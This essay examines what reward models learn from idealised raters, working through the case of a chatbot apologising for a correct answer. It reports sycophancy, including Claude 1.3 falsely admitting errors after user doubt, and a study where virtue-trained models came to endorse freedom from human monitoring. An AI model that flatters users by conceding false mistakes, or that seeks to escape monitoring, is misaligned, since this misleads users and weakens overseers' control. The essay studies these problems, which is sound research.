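# What reward models trained on idealised rater judgements end up rewarding

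## What is a reward model trained on idealised judgements?

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a score to any output of an AI system. It learns how to score from raters, who may be people or other AI systems. Developers then use the scores to train a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters are often hurried, poorly informed or open to flattery, so developers and theorists try to bring their ratings closer to those of an informed, impartial and reflective judge. An idealised rater is one whose judgements stand in for that judge's.

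Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of the UK, and the chatbot answers London. The user objects that this is completely false. The chatbot apologises and repeats that the capital is London, and the user calms down. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) begins with a version of this exchange in which the chatbot also gives way and says the capital is Edinburgh. The milder version is more instructive because only the apology is wrong. A rater may well prefer the apologetic reply to a plain restatement of the answer, and the reward model will then learn to score it higher.

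A rater who gives a high score to an apology when the chatbot did nothing wrong may be rewarding courtesy or the calming of the user, or may have taken the apology as a sign of a real mistake. An apology has appropriate grounds, meaning the features of the case that make it merited, and the main one is a real fault. In *Chatbot Apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) borrow the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a full apology, which includes, near the top, accepting responsibility for a wrong. A chatbot that did nothing wrong has no responsibility to accept. Calming the user is an instrumental benefit, meaning a good effect of the apology that doesn't make it merited. The same distinction applies to other traits, which are recurring features of a model's conduct that a rater can recognise. Modesty about a claim, for example, is merited when the claim is uncertain,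 and it also happens to make a speaker likeable.

Undeserved apologies are common enough to matter. Alnasser and colleagues challenged 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. A third contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the model kept its original claim. That figure covers advice and explanations as well as facts, so some of the apologies may have been deserved. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked specifically at correct answers and found that the assistant Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions after the user expressed doubt. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a later ChatGPT apologised for advice it had never given about planting radishes.

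"Apologise" is a loose term in all these cases. Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot only produces text in the form of an apology, since it lacks the agency that a real apology requires. They allow that a user could still learn something about the world from such text if the chatbot apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and didn't apologise when it had made none. The user can't learn this from a chatbot that apologises regardless of fault.

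### From choices to scores

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three stages: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the policy against the reward model. The feedback usually consists of choices. Developers sample two replies, A and B, to the same prompt x, and a rater picks the better one. If several raters judge the same pair, the developers have to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote.

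To turn choices into scores, most developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* sets it out, the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself, and adding ten to every score changes none of the predictions.

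Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Each pair contributes a penalty of −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), which is about 0.13 if the network scores the chosen reply two points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. Training reduces the total penalty over all pairs, usually with an extra term that discourages extreme solutions. The policy then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its expected score, typically with a further penalty for moving too far from its starting model.

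In the London example, if 73 raters in 100 choose the reply with the apology, the fitted scores put it about one point ahead of the plain one, and the policy learns to apologise in similar cases. The lead would be the same whatever their reasons. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert remarks that modelling preferences at best compresses many dimensions into a single number, and that raters' preferences can shift as they work through a long batch, although the method treats their choices as independent. Casper and colleagues describe a deeper problem, which is that the reward model learns what people approve of. This may differ from what is good, and a policy can exploit the difference. Idealising the rater is an attempt to narrow that gap in the judgements themselves.

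### Four ways to idealise the rater

Sharma and colleagues concluded that training should go beyond "unaided, non-expert human ratings". There are broadly four ways to do this, at very different stages of development. Developers have selected better human raters and have built AI raters that follow written principles. A third approach is to correct raters' errors statistically, which has not quite been done, though a closely related method works. The fourth, asking ordinary raters to answer as an ideal judge would, is still only a proposal for training reward models.

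That last one is the easiest, since it only requires adding a sentence to the raters' guidelines that tells them to choose the reply a fully informed and impartial judge would choose. The nearest proposal is in *AI safety requires a shift to character-based, virtue-centered alignment*, where Mizumoto, Udengaard and colleagues suggest training on people's judgements of what an ideally virtuous person would do. In existing practice, raters are told to adopt somebody else's standpoint, but not an ideal one. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with raters who followed the researchers' written instructions and asked them about hard cases in a shared chat room. As Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the researchers openly wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so the standpoint the raters adopted was their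 employers'. An instruction also doesn't add to what a rater knows, so someone who fails to notice that the chatbot was right will assume that the ideal judge would fail to notice too.

Giving raters more expertise, time or help addresses that problem directly. When Anthropic's researchers collected ratings in 2022, Coyne reports, they chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. These were capable lay people, and nobody claimed they were ideal judges. Extra time may not be enough, either. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and others in which evaluators of machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. In an easy case like the capital of the UK, a better-equipped rater will at least see that the chatbot made no mistake, and so won't prefer the apology out of a belief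 that it did. But the rater may still prefer the apology because it is soothing.

Developers could instead leave the raters alone and correct the labels afterwards. If they knew that raters favour apologetic replies by some fixed margin, they could subtract it. The closest built example is "jury learning", which Gordon and others introduced in 2022 and tested on classifying toxic comments. Their system models each annotator separately and lets its user decide which people, in what proportions, determine the verdict. This changes whose opinions count but doesn't correct errors in them. To correct an error, developers must know what it is, and Casper and colleagues think that feedback on difficult tasks is typically biased in unknown ways. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, also notes that moving from the preferences people show to the ones they would have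 if better informed takes a "corrective lens or filter", and that the method then no longer rests on observation alone. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether a liking for needless apologies is a mistake or a matter of taste.

The AI rater is the most developed of the four. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model compares replies using written principles, and its choices replace human ones. Coyne reports that early studies found AI feedback about as good as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and it is much cheaper. How close such a rater comes to an ideal judge depends heavily on the wording of the principles. Under one principle, the rater simply picks the reply that is "more ethical and moral". Under another, the criteria include which reply is "least likely to offend a socially-aware audience". That criterion concerns the reply's effect on its readers, so the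 needless apology does rather well on it.

### An ideal judge or an ideal agent?

Developers can idealise either the person who judges or the agent she imagines. An ideal judge, whom moral philosophers call an ideal observer, is an informed, impartial and reflective person who approves or disapproves of the chatbot's reply. Alternatively, an ordinary person, with all her gaps in knowledge and biases, can ask herself what an ideally good agent would do in the chatbot's place. Mizumoto and colleagues propose this second approach. *Constitutional AI* mixes the two, since some of its principles favour the more ethical reply and others favour what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

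The two questions can have different answers for the same reply. A kind and wise woman who hears a stranger insist that London is not the capital might well say sorry, out of tact. A rater who has her in mind will score a chatbot's apology higher. An ideal judge would know that the chatbot had made no error, and might object that apologising suggests to the user that it had. Also, what suits a good person may not suit a chatbot. Smith's list includes the standing to accept blame and the appropriate emotions, and Magnus and colleagues deny that chatbots have either.

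Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) offer some evidence on that problem in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*. They built an ideal-agent standard by writing principles based on Aristotle's account of how rational agents flourish. They then had an AI critic rewrite replies to fit those principles and trained other models on the rewritten replies. As this training increased, the models endorsed more of the attitudes that the researchers consider dangerous in a very capable AI. The attitudes tested include a desire for freedom from constant human monitoring, and they may be perfectly good in a citizen. The experiment used no reward model, so it provides evidence about the standard but not about how a reward model would score it.

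The main difficulty with the ideal judge is deciding how much to build into "ideal". Gabriel considers an AI that does what its user would want if the user were rational and informed. He thinks this would avoid many errors of information and reasoning, but he cites David Hume for the view that full information and skill in choosing means are compatible with any end, including harmful ones. A perfectly informed rater could still want only to be soothed by a chatbot. Several philosophers add that a truly rational judge also has the right ends, though Gabriel observes that they agree little on which ends those are. He also argues that in practice an AI can only align with beliefs about value, not with value itself, which applies to both figures. A reward model trained on an idealised rater's judgements therefore learns somebody's belief about the ideal.

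### What is the rater's verdict for?

Even a good verdict can be used in several ways, and Coyne complains that developers rarely make clear which one they intend. On his account, raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Which role they have affects how a developer ought to run the whole process.

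| Role | Why a verdict counts | Whom to choose | What disagreement among raters means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | It matches what the designers would say | People who agree with the designers | Noise |
| Evidence about facts | The rater is in a position to know | People with relevant expertise | Somebody has made an error |
| Evidence about a community's views | The rater belongs to the community or reads it well | A representative sample, or good detectors of opinion | Opinion really is divided |
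| Authority | The rater helps to represent the public | A random, representative sample | A dispute to settle fairly, for instance by majority |

Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension, partly because OpenAI tended to turn away candidate raters who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. He places Anthropic's 2022 ratings under evidence, because the crowdworkers could mostly interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. He places jury learning under authority.

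Of these roles, idealised raters make most sense as sources of evidence about facts, where more knowledge means better evidence. They fit badly with authority. A panel speaks for the public only because it is a representative sample, so a developer who replaces its members with experts, or corrects their votes, removes the basis for its authority. Under extension, an ideal rater would merely be a faithful copy of the designers. Coyne allows an exception when designers themselves want the ratings to track some independent standard, in which case they should choose raters for their ability to track it. Most attempts to idealise raters seem to be of this kind. They also carry a risk that Coyne calls misattribution, in which a developer presents the scores as the work of independent judges while keeping much of the control. *Constitutional AI* uses principles that its designers chose and that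 are specific enough to encode some of their own preferences.

A needless apology falls under more than one of these headings. Whether the chatbot made an error is a question of fact, so by Coyne's criteria the developer needs evidence from people who know. Whether good manners call for a "sorry" anyway depends on what a community expects, and a representative sample would be the better source. The rater normally gives one verdict that covers both questions. The instructions seldom help. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne doubts that a rater could tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own view. One rater may choose the apology because she thinks the company would like it, and another because people in her town always say sorry, but the reward model fits a single set of scores to both choices.

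## Can an ideal judge approve of a trait for the wrong reason?

A judge can know everything and favour nobody, and still approve of something for reasons that don't bear on whether it deserves approval. A rater who prefers the needless apology because people in her town always say sorry is following a local habit, and perhaps she also knows too little. We might hope that an ideal judge would avoid both faults. Some moral philosophers have gone further and claimed that being good simply consists in being what such a judge would approve of. On that view, the judge's reasons hardly matter. Nobody has built such a judge, so the evidence consists of arguments and invented cases rather than experiments.

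### From Hume's spectator to fitting attitudes

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought ordinary people call a trait a virtue when merely contemplating it pleases them in a particular way. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, quotes his list of four sources of this pleasure: a trait may be useful or agreeable, either to the person who has it or to others. Such feelings vary with distance, because we sympathise more readily with friends than with strangers. Hume therefore asked the spectator to take up a "general point of view". As Ben-Moshe explains in *Hume's General Point of View*, she sets her own interests aside and sympathises with the people who regularly deal with the person she is judging. She also judges a trait by its usual effects, so a generous man in prison still counts as generous although he can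 help nobody.

A chatbot's readiness to apologise does rather well by this standard, because users find it agreeable and it usually calms them down. Hume could still object to the apology in the London case, but his objection would also have to be based on effects. He might point out, for instance, that users learn nothing from a chatbot that always apologises.

Adam Smith objected to Hume's account in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), arguing that if usefulness were all we approved of in virtue, we would praise a man for the same reason we commend a chest of drawers. Smith accepted that virtues are useful and that noticing their usefulness adds to our approval, but he claimed that we first approve of a person's response because it suits its occasion, as gratitude suits a kindness. Hume had anticipated this objection and answered that useful people and useful objects arouse different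 feelings in us. That seems true, but it doesn't quite answer Smith's objection, which concerns our reason for approving of the man.

Roderick Firth's "ideal observer" (1952) knows every non-ethical fact, can perceive or imagine all of them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. On his account, an ethical judgement is true or false depending on how she would react. Firth admitted that any plausible description of her would be a partial description of God, and Ben-Moshe objects that this leaves it unclear how we could know her reactions or why they should bind us. Sayre-McCord argues that Hume's standard was never an ideal observer, because Hume wanted a point of view that people could share to settle their disagreements, and Firth's observer is inaccessible to them.

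Fitting-attitude theorists hold that a person is admirable if admiration fits her, meaning that she merits it, so their account needs no particular judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* contrasts this with the view that a person is admirable because anyone who knew all the facts and reflected on them would admire her. That view describes how informed people would respond, whereas fitting-attitude theorists add that they would be right to respond that way. Many of these theorists explain fittingness in terms of reasons. On the version T. M. Scanlon popularised in 1998, a thing is valuable if it has properties that give us reasons to respond to it favourably, for example by admiring or protecting it.

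### The demon who wants admiration

Roger Crisp (2000) found a problem for theories that define being valuable as being something we have reasons to favour. If an evil demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a saucer of mud, you have a very good reason to prefer the mud. The definition then implies that the mud is valuable. Since it isn't, either the definition is false or the demon's threat is not the kind of reason it refers to.

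Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, changed the story so that the demon demands admiration for himself. His determination to punish anyone who refuses is a strong reason to admire him, but it doesn't make him admirable, and if anything makes him worse. They call this the problem of the "wrong kind of reasons", meaning considerations that favour approving of something without showing that it merits approval.

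Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson (2000) gave an example that doesn't need a demon. They imagined a rich, generous but touchy friend who will give you less if he suspects you of envying his possessions. That gives you an excellent reason not to envy him, but his possessions are just as enviable as before. D'Arms and Jacobson also warned against the "moralistic fallacy" of inferring that an emotion doesn't fit its object because feeling it would be wrong or vicious. A rater makes a similar mistake if she concludes that a humble reply is good because it would be mean to mark it down.

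Now suppose the demon threatens to hurt a hundred strangers unless Firth's observer admires him. She has nothing to gain and isn't afraid, so she is as disinterested and dispassionate as Firth requires. Her omniscience doesn't help, because she knows that the threat is real and exactly how much pain it involves. A judge who had never heard of the threat wouldn't be tempted to admire him because of it.

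A defender of Firth may answer that the theory concerns what the observer would feel, and that she would feel only contempt for the demon, whatever the benefits of admiring him. She might, but nothing in Firth's list of her qualities guarantees it. The defender could add a condition that only facts relevant to merit affect her approval, but this gives the right answer by assuming the notion of merit, which the theory was meant to explain. Ben-Moshe makes the general point that it would be circular to define the ideal conditions as the ones in which judges get the right results.

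Another idea is to ask what the judge would approve of if nobody threatened her. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the demon could offer a reward instead. We might then exclude rewards and every other effect of her attitude, but some attitudes may be worth having in themselves. Someone who believes that only states of mind have value of their own may think that loving a landscape is one of the valuable ones. He then has a reason to love the landscape that doesn't depend on any effect of loving it, although he denies that the landscape has value of its own.

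### Two ways to approve for a benefit

A benefit can lead a rater to give a high score in two ways. She may approve of a chatbot's needless apology because the apology has a good effect, such as calming the user, or because her approval will have one. Suppose she finds the chatbot arrogant and wants it to become more modest. She knows that developers will train it on her choices, so she picks the apology, though she doesn't believe that the chatbot owed the user one or that it did the user any good. People who give feedback to a learner do sometimes choose their ratings in order to teach it.

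Rating in order to teach closely resembles admiring the demon to avoid punishment, since in both cases the benefit comes from the approval. The calming effect is a less clear case because it comes from the apology. Whether it is the wrong kind of reason depends on what the developers asked. It is the right thing to consider if they want to know how well the reply comforted the user, but irrelevant if they want to know whether the chatbot had anything to apologise for.

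More information makes it easier for a judge to rate replies for what they will teach the policy, rather than on their merits. A rater who doesn't know what happens to her ratings can't choose them for their effect on training. An ideally informed judge would know that a policy was going to learn from her ratings, and she could predict what it would learn. If she also cared about the results, she would have a strong reason to depart from the merits whenever that improved the policy. For instance, she might mark down a properly candid reply because she foresaw that rewarding it would make the policy rude to other users.

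Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) write in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying "gets things right", while someone who gives the same amount because it makes him look good does not. They treat this as a question about whether the response fits the situation, which they keep separate from whether the donation was right. A rater's approval is also a response to a situation, so two raters may give the same high score when only one of them has responded to what matters in the case.

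### Can a rule keep the wrong reasons out?

Derek Parfit's distinction between object-given and state-given reasons could help developers exclude some wrong reasons for approval, but not all. Object-given reasons come from facts about the thing towards which one has an attitude, while state-given reasons come from facts about having the attitude. For example, the mud's brown colour is a fact about the mud, while the pain you would avoid by preferring it is a fact about the preference. Developers could tell raters to consider only the reply and never the consequences of scoring it. Raters then couldn't pick the apology in order to teach modesty, but they could still pick it because it calms the user, since that is a fact about the apology.

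Even when the purpose of rating is to teach, the rule is less secure than it looks. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that for every property of an attitude there is a matching property of its object. If preferring the mud would save you from pain, then the mud has the property that preferring it would save you from pain. Counting only genuine features of the object might exclude this property, but it would not exclude the case of the demon who wants admiration, because his determination to punish people is a genuine feature of him.

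A model could have a similar feature. Suppose a low score for one needless apology would also train it to stop admitting real mistakes. This brittleness in the model gives the rater a reason to score the apology highly, but it doesn't make the apology any more deserved.

The distinction can also exclude good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mark Schroeder's example of a person who will soon learn more about a decision and so has a good reason not to form an intention yet. That reason bears on the intention, not on whether the act is worthwhile. A rater who delays her verdict until she has looked up the capital of the UK has much the same kind of reason, and developers would be foolish to forbid the delay.

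A stricter rule would have the judge consider only an object's internal features and ignore its relations to everything else. G. E. Moore and others thought that a thing's value for its own sake rests only on such features. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen disagree, because we can reasonably prize a vase for its rarity or a dress for having belonged to Princess Diana. This rule would work very badly for raters. Any mistake that merited an apology came earlier in the conversation, so a judge who looked only at the apology could score its tone but not whether it was warranted.

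Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen put more hope in the idea that a right reason has a "dual role", in that it both justifies an attitude and is what one favours the object for. A woman's courage, for example, gives us a reason to admire her and is also what we admire her for. By contrast, you might have reason to care for a friend because caring will make you happier, but you care for him for his kindness, his humour or the things you have done together. If you cared for him for the sake of your own happiness, it would probably not make you happier.

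The dual role gives raters a fairly simple way to check a reason, by including it in their praise. A rater who says "I approve of this apology because it owns up to an error" is praising the apology, while one who says "I approve of it because my approval will make the model more modest" is explaining why giving praise might be useful. But the rater who approves of the apology because it soothes the user passes the check, since the soothing effect is also what she likes about the apology.

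Folke Tersman's version of the demon also passes the test that the same fact must justify an attitude and supply its content. This demon demands admiration precisely for his determination to punish anyone who doesn't admire him for it. That determination justifies the admiration and is also what we admire, but the demon is as despicable as ever. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen report a repair that D'Arms suggested to them. Admiration is concerned with strengths, shame with weaknesses and amusement with incongruity, and a right reason has to justify an attitude by bearing on its concern. The demon's determination doesn't do this, because it justifies admiration only through our wish to avoid punishment. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen worry that words like "strength" are already value words, so defining value in these terms would be circular.

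This circularity doesn't matter to a developer, because he isn't trying to define value and can tell raters that an apology is concerned with fault. The rater who likes to see users soothed then fails the check if she has to judge the apology as an apology, but she still passes if she has to judge the whole reply by how it leaves the user feeling. The repair therefore works only after someone has decided what the raters' approval is about.

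### Are they reasons at all?

Parfit and Allan Gibbard reply more radically, denying that the benefits of an attitude are reasons for it. In Gibbard's example, Cleopatra has unjustly ordered an execution. Gibbard concludes that it is rational for her courtier to be angry, even though anger will do him no good, and also rational for him to want not to be angry. By the same reasoning, the demon's threat gives you a reason to want to admire him, or to make yourself admire him if you can, but no reason to admire him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem* compares this case to Pascal's wager. Philosophers who hold this view can say that the rewards of faith give Pascal a reason to get himself to believe in God, but no reason to believe.

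Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen see no good argument that useful effects are reasons for actions but not for attitudes such as admiration. They add that even if this distinction were correct, it wouldn't help much, because we would still need to explain what makes one consideration a reason to admire the demon and another only a reason to want to admire him.

The problem is simpler with raters, because a rater can pick a reply at will, even if she can't admire it at will. Picking is an action, and nobody in this debate denies that good effects can be reasons for actions. The rater who picks the apology to teach modesty therefore has a real reason for her choice, but no reason to think well of the apology. The developers collect her choice, not her opinion of the apology.

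Other philosophers conclude that defining value in terms of reasons was a mistake. In *Fittingness First*, McHugh and Way take fittingness as basic and use it to explain reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that the demon's threat doesn't make it fitting to value the mud, but no attempt to distinguish the right kind of reason from the wrong kind without the notion of fittingness has won wide acceptance. Still, the notion is little help to a rater who can't already tell which considerations bear on whether a response is fitting. In *The Wrong Kind of Reasons*, Nye raises the worry that, without some further account, talk of fittingness may only label the difference.

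### Why make the judge ideal?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why philosophers who think an ideal judge's response makes something valuable require the judge to be ideal. If you want to know the time, you will prefer to ask someone with good eyesight and an accurate watch because she is more likely to be right. That reason works because the time doesn't depend on what she says. Enoch argues that these philosophers can't give the same reason, because on their view there is no independent fact for the judge to get right. They need another explanation of why an informed response should count and an uninformed one should not. Otherwise, they seem to have idealised the judge only to avoid embarrassing results.

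Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends the idealisers, at least on the question of what is good for a person. In one of his examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Information seems to matter here even if her own attitudes determine what is good for her, because without it her wish is hardly a wish for the marriage she would actually get. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the dispute continues.

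Developers can often justify idealising their raters in the straightforward way, since whether the chatbot made a mistake about the capital of the UK doesn't depend on any rater. It also makes sense to object to a rater's reasons. A rater who picks the apology to teach modesty is like someone who tells you it is later than it is so that you will hurry. Both may mean well and be able to judge accurately, but the rater's choice is no longer evidence about whether the chatbot made a mistake.

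This objection fails if the ideal judge's approval is what makes a reply good, because the reply would then be good whatever her motive for approving. So anyone who thinks an ideal judge could approve for the wrong reason is relying on some standard other than her approval. An agreed account of what apologies are for would be enough, so the standard needn't be a moral fact.

### When usefulness is the right ground

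Smith's objection was about people, and a chatbot is arguably more like his chest of drawers. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen quote John Rawls's definition of a good X as one that has, to a higher degree than average, the properties it is rational to want in an X, given what people use X's for. By this definition, a toaster that browns bread more evenly than average is a good one, whatever the reason it does so. If a chatbot is a tool, and if Magnus and colleagues are right that it lacks the agency for a real apology, then usefulness may be what a rater should approve of.

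This is correct for many traits, but whether it favours the needless apology depends on what the tool is for. Drivers have fuel gauges to know how much fuel is left, so a gauge that always reads full is a bad one, even if it reassures them. A user who asks for a capital city probably wants to know its name, and perhaps also how far to trust the answer, and an apology for a correct answer misleads him about how far to trust it. This might be different for a chatbot whose purpose is to comfort lonely people. In either case, the good effects of approving of the apology wouldn't make the apology itself good, just as a demon's threat to hurt people who don't praise a toaster wouldn't make it a good toaster.

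Usefulness can be the right reason to approve even of a person. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen remark that we may value a life for its own sake because it is useful to others. A developer therefore can't identify the wrong reasons simply by picking out those that mention an effect.

A consequentialist, who thinks that only outcomes ultimately matter, may say that every trait earns approval through its effects. On this view, candour is good because people who hear the truth make better decisions, and the calming effect of an apology is a proper reason to approve of it, though the rater must weigh that effect against the harm of misleading the user. Some consequentialists would even recommend choosing ratings to teach the model. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that when we distribute praise we should mainly consider how useful the praise is, not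 how useful the quality is. A rater who took his advice might give no credit for a useful trait that the model already has in abundance, and a great deal for one that it lacks.

That could be a sensible way to train a model, but Sidgwick's rater isn't reporting how useful a trait is. A developer who read her scores that way would overrate scarce traits and underrate common ones, which is a mistake by Sidgwick's own standards. Consequentialists also need the distinction for another reason. Many hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good for its own sake, accept that people who pursue nothing but pleasure get less of it. They therefore have reasons to pursue knowledge or freedom for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe that a hedonist who couldn't set these reasons aside as the wrong kind would have to conclude that knowledge is good for its own sake, and so give up hedonism.

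### Brevity, candour and apology

Brevity is the easiest trait to justify by its usefulness. A short reply saves the user time when he needs no more, and there seems little reason to look for a deeper merit. But a rater can still approve of brevity for the wrong reason. If she has forty more pairs to compare, she may prefer whatever she can read quickly, though an ideal judge with unlimited time wouldn't. She may also choose a short answer about a medicine, even though it omits an important warning, because she thinks the model is generally too wordy and wants to train it to be briefer. An ideal judge might do the same if she expected the training to help enough other users. She would be right about that benefit, but this reply would still be too short without the warning.

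Candour is a harder case. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his novel is good, and it isn't. A candid reply will help him decide what to do next, and it may lead him to trust the chatbot. A judge who approved of candour only for the trust it creates would have to approve equally of a reply that promised to be brutally honest and then flattered him, provided he never found out. Most people would say the flattering reply lacks what made the candid one good. A consequentialist can agree in most cases, because flattery leads to bad decisions and people often find out. But her agreement depends on those facts, while a follower of Smith will say that the man asked a sincere question and the true answer suited it.

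Candour can also lose its merit. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest that a murderer's courage may give us no reason to admire him, although courage usually does. Similarly, a candid remark about the man's writing may deserve no credit if he only asked for help with his printer. If he did ask about his writing, a rater might still mark down a candid answer because the policy might become rude. But that answer would keep all its merit, and the rater would just have a stronger reason to score it low.

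In the London case, more information only stops the judge from believing that the chatbot made a mistake. She may still approve of the apology because she wants to calm the user or have a more modest chatbot, and she will know more about both benefits than an ordinary rater does. Whether the apology is justified also depends on its wording. "I'm sorry, I was wrong" requires a mistake, while "I'm sorry this is frustrating" expresses sympathy and requires only that the user is frustrated. If the reply says only "I apologise" and repeats that the capital is London, a careful judge may find it good as comfort and bad as an account of what happened, but she can give it only one score.

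## If the reward model sees only verdicts, why do the reasons matter?

A reward model learns from labels that record which reply a rater chose, but not why. Two raters who always make the same choices therefore supply the same data, even if their reasons are entirely different, so a developer might reasonably conclude that the reasons don't matter.

AI raters can write out their reasons, so it is easy to see when they agree with experts for different reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, picked the reply that human experts preferred about equally often, but o3-mini's stated reasons matched the experts' reasons almost 50% less. In one case, both models correctly preferred the same set of adverts for a product called Tips. The experts and o3 pointed out that the losing adverts left out the product's name, whereas o3-mini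 cited the winner's emoji, a reason that would presumably apply just as well to adverts that left out the name.

### Telling two raters apart

Suppose Anna and Ben compare pairs of replies that differ only in whether they include an apology. Anna thinks an apology should answer a real mistake, so she values it at +1 when there is a mistake and −1 when there is none. Ben likes apologies because they calm users, so he always values them at +1. If every conversation contains a mistake, Anna and Ben will each choose the apology in about 73% of pairs under the Bradley–Terry formula, and nobody could tell from the labels which of them had considered whether there was a mistake.

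More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that even unlimited comparisons don't constrain the reward at all for events that can't occur in the training environment. If chatbots in the training data apologise only for real mistakes, a needless apology is such an event. Its score will depend mostly on how the network generalises, and if apologies usually won in training, the network will probably score them highly everywhere.

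A crossed test can tell the two raters apart because it varies the fault and the apology independently. In the version with a fault, the chatbot says that the capital of the UK is Edinburgh, the user objects, and the chatbot corrects the answer to London. In the version without one, the chatbot says London, the user wrongly objects, and the chatbot repeats London. Developers write each final reply with and without an apology, have the reward model score all four, and calculate:

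C = [ r(fault, apology) − r(fault, no apology) ] − [ r(no fault, apology) − r(no fault, no apology) ]

Each bracket is a premium, the number of points the apology adds. A reward model that reproduced Anna's values would have C = 1 − (−1) = 2, and one that reproduced Ben's would have C = 1 − 1 = 0.

The score of a deserved apology shouldn't be compared directly with that of a needless one, because the two apologies answer different prompts. Raters' choices determine only the differences between replies to the same prompt, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. Subtracting scores within each conversation first leaves only the effect of the fault on the value of the apology, which statisticians call an interaction. Many other traits should show one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which is worth more in a summary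 than in creative writing.

A high C isn't enough by itself. A model that adds three points for a deserved apology and one point for a needless one also has C = 2, but it still rewards needless apologies. Developers therefore also need to look at the two premiums separately.

### Good grounds are not enough

Now suppose that Anna does all the labelling, that 90% of the conversations contain a mistake, and that the reward model can't detect mistakes. Perhaps she looked up the answers and the model has no way to check them. Over all the conversations, she chooses the apology in this share of pairs:

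0.9 × σ(1) + 0.1 × σ(−1) = 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 ≈ 0.685

A 68.5% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of ln(0.685 / 0.315), or about 0.78 points. Since the reward model can't tell the conversations apart, it fits the labels best by adding 0.78 points for every apology. C is then 0, as it would be with Ben's labels, even though Anna's grounds were right throughout.

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call such a fact "hidden context", meaning that it influences the rater's choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs. They prove that the model ranks replies by their average chance of beating the alternatives, so replies that suit the most common situation tend to rank highest. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' ratings. Most users have high incomes and would rather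 not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, so poorer students miss information they need.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling different raters' choices can give a rater an incentive to misreport her preferences. Anna might have a similar incentive. If she knew that the reward model couldn't detect mistakes, and she thought needless apologies did more harm than missing ones, she might reject deserved apologies to lower the premium. She would then be rating to teach the model, and her labels would no longer show which apologies she thought were deserved.

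An ordinary accuracy check would hardly reveal the problem. Anna's choices are partly random, so even a perfect model of her values would predict only 73.1% of them correctly. The model that can't detect mistakes always predicts that she will choose the apology, and it is right 68.5% of the time.

A reward model may also fail to penalise a fault that it could detect. In 2023 Casper and colleagues listed this kind of failure among the fundamental limitations of RLHF, warning that reward models can misgeneralise "even from correctly-labeled training data". A model misgeneralises when it applies to new cases a pattern that fitted the old ones only by coincidence. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right. AI agents trained on it can learn to run to the right rather than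 to get the coin.

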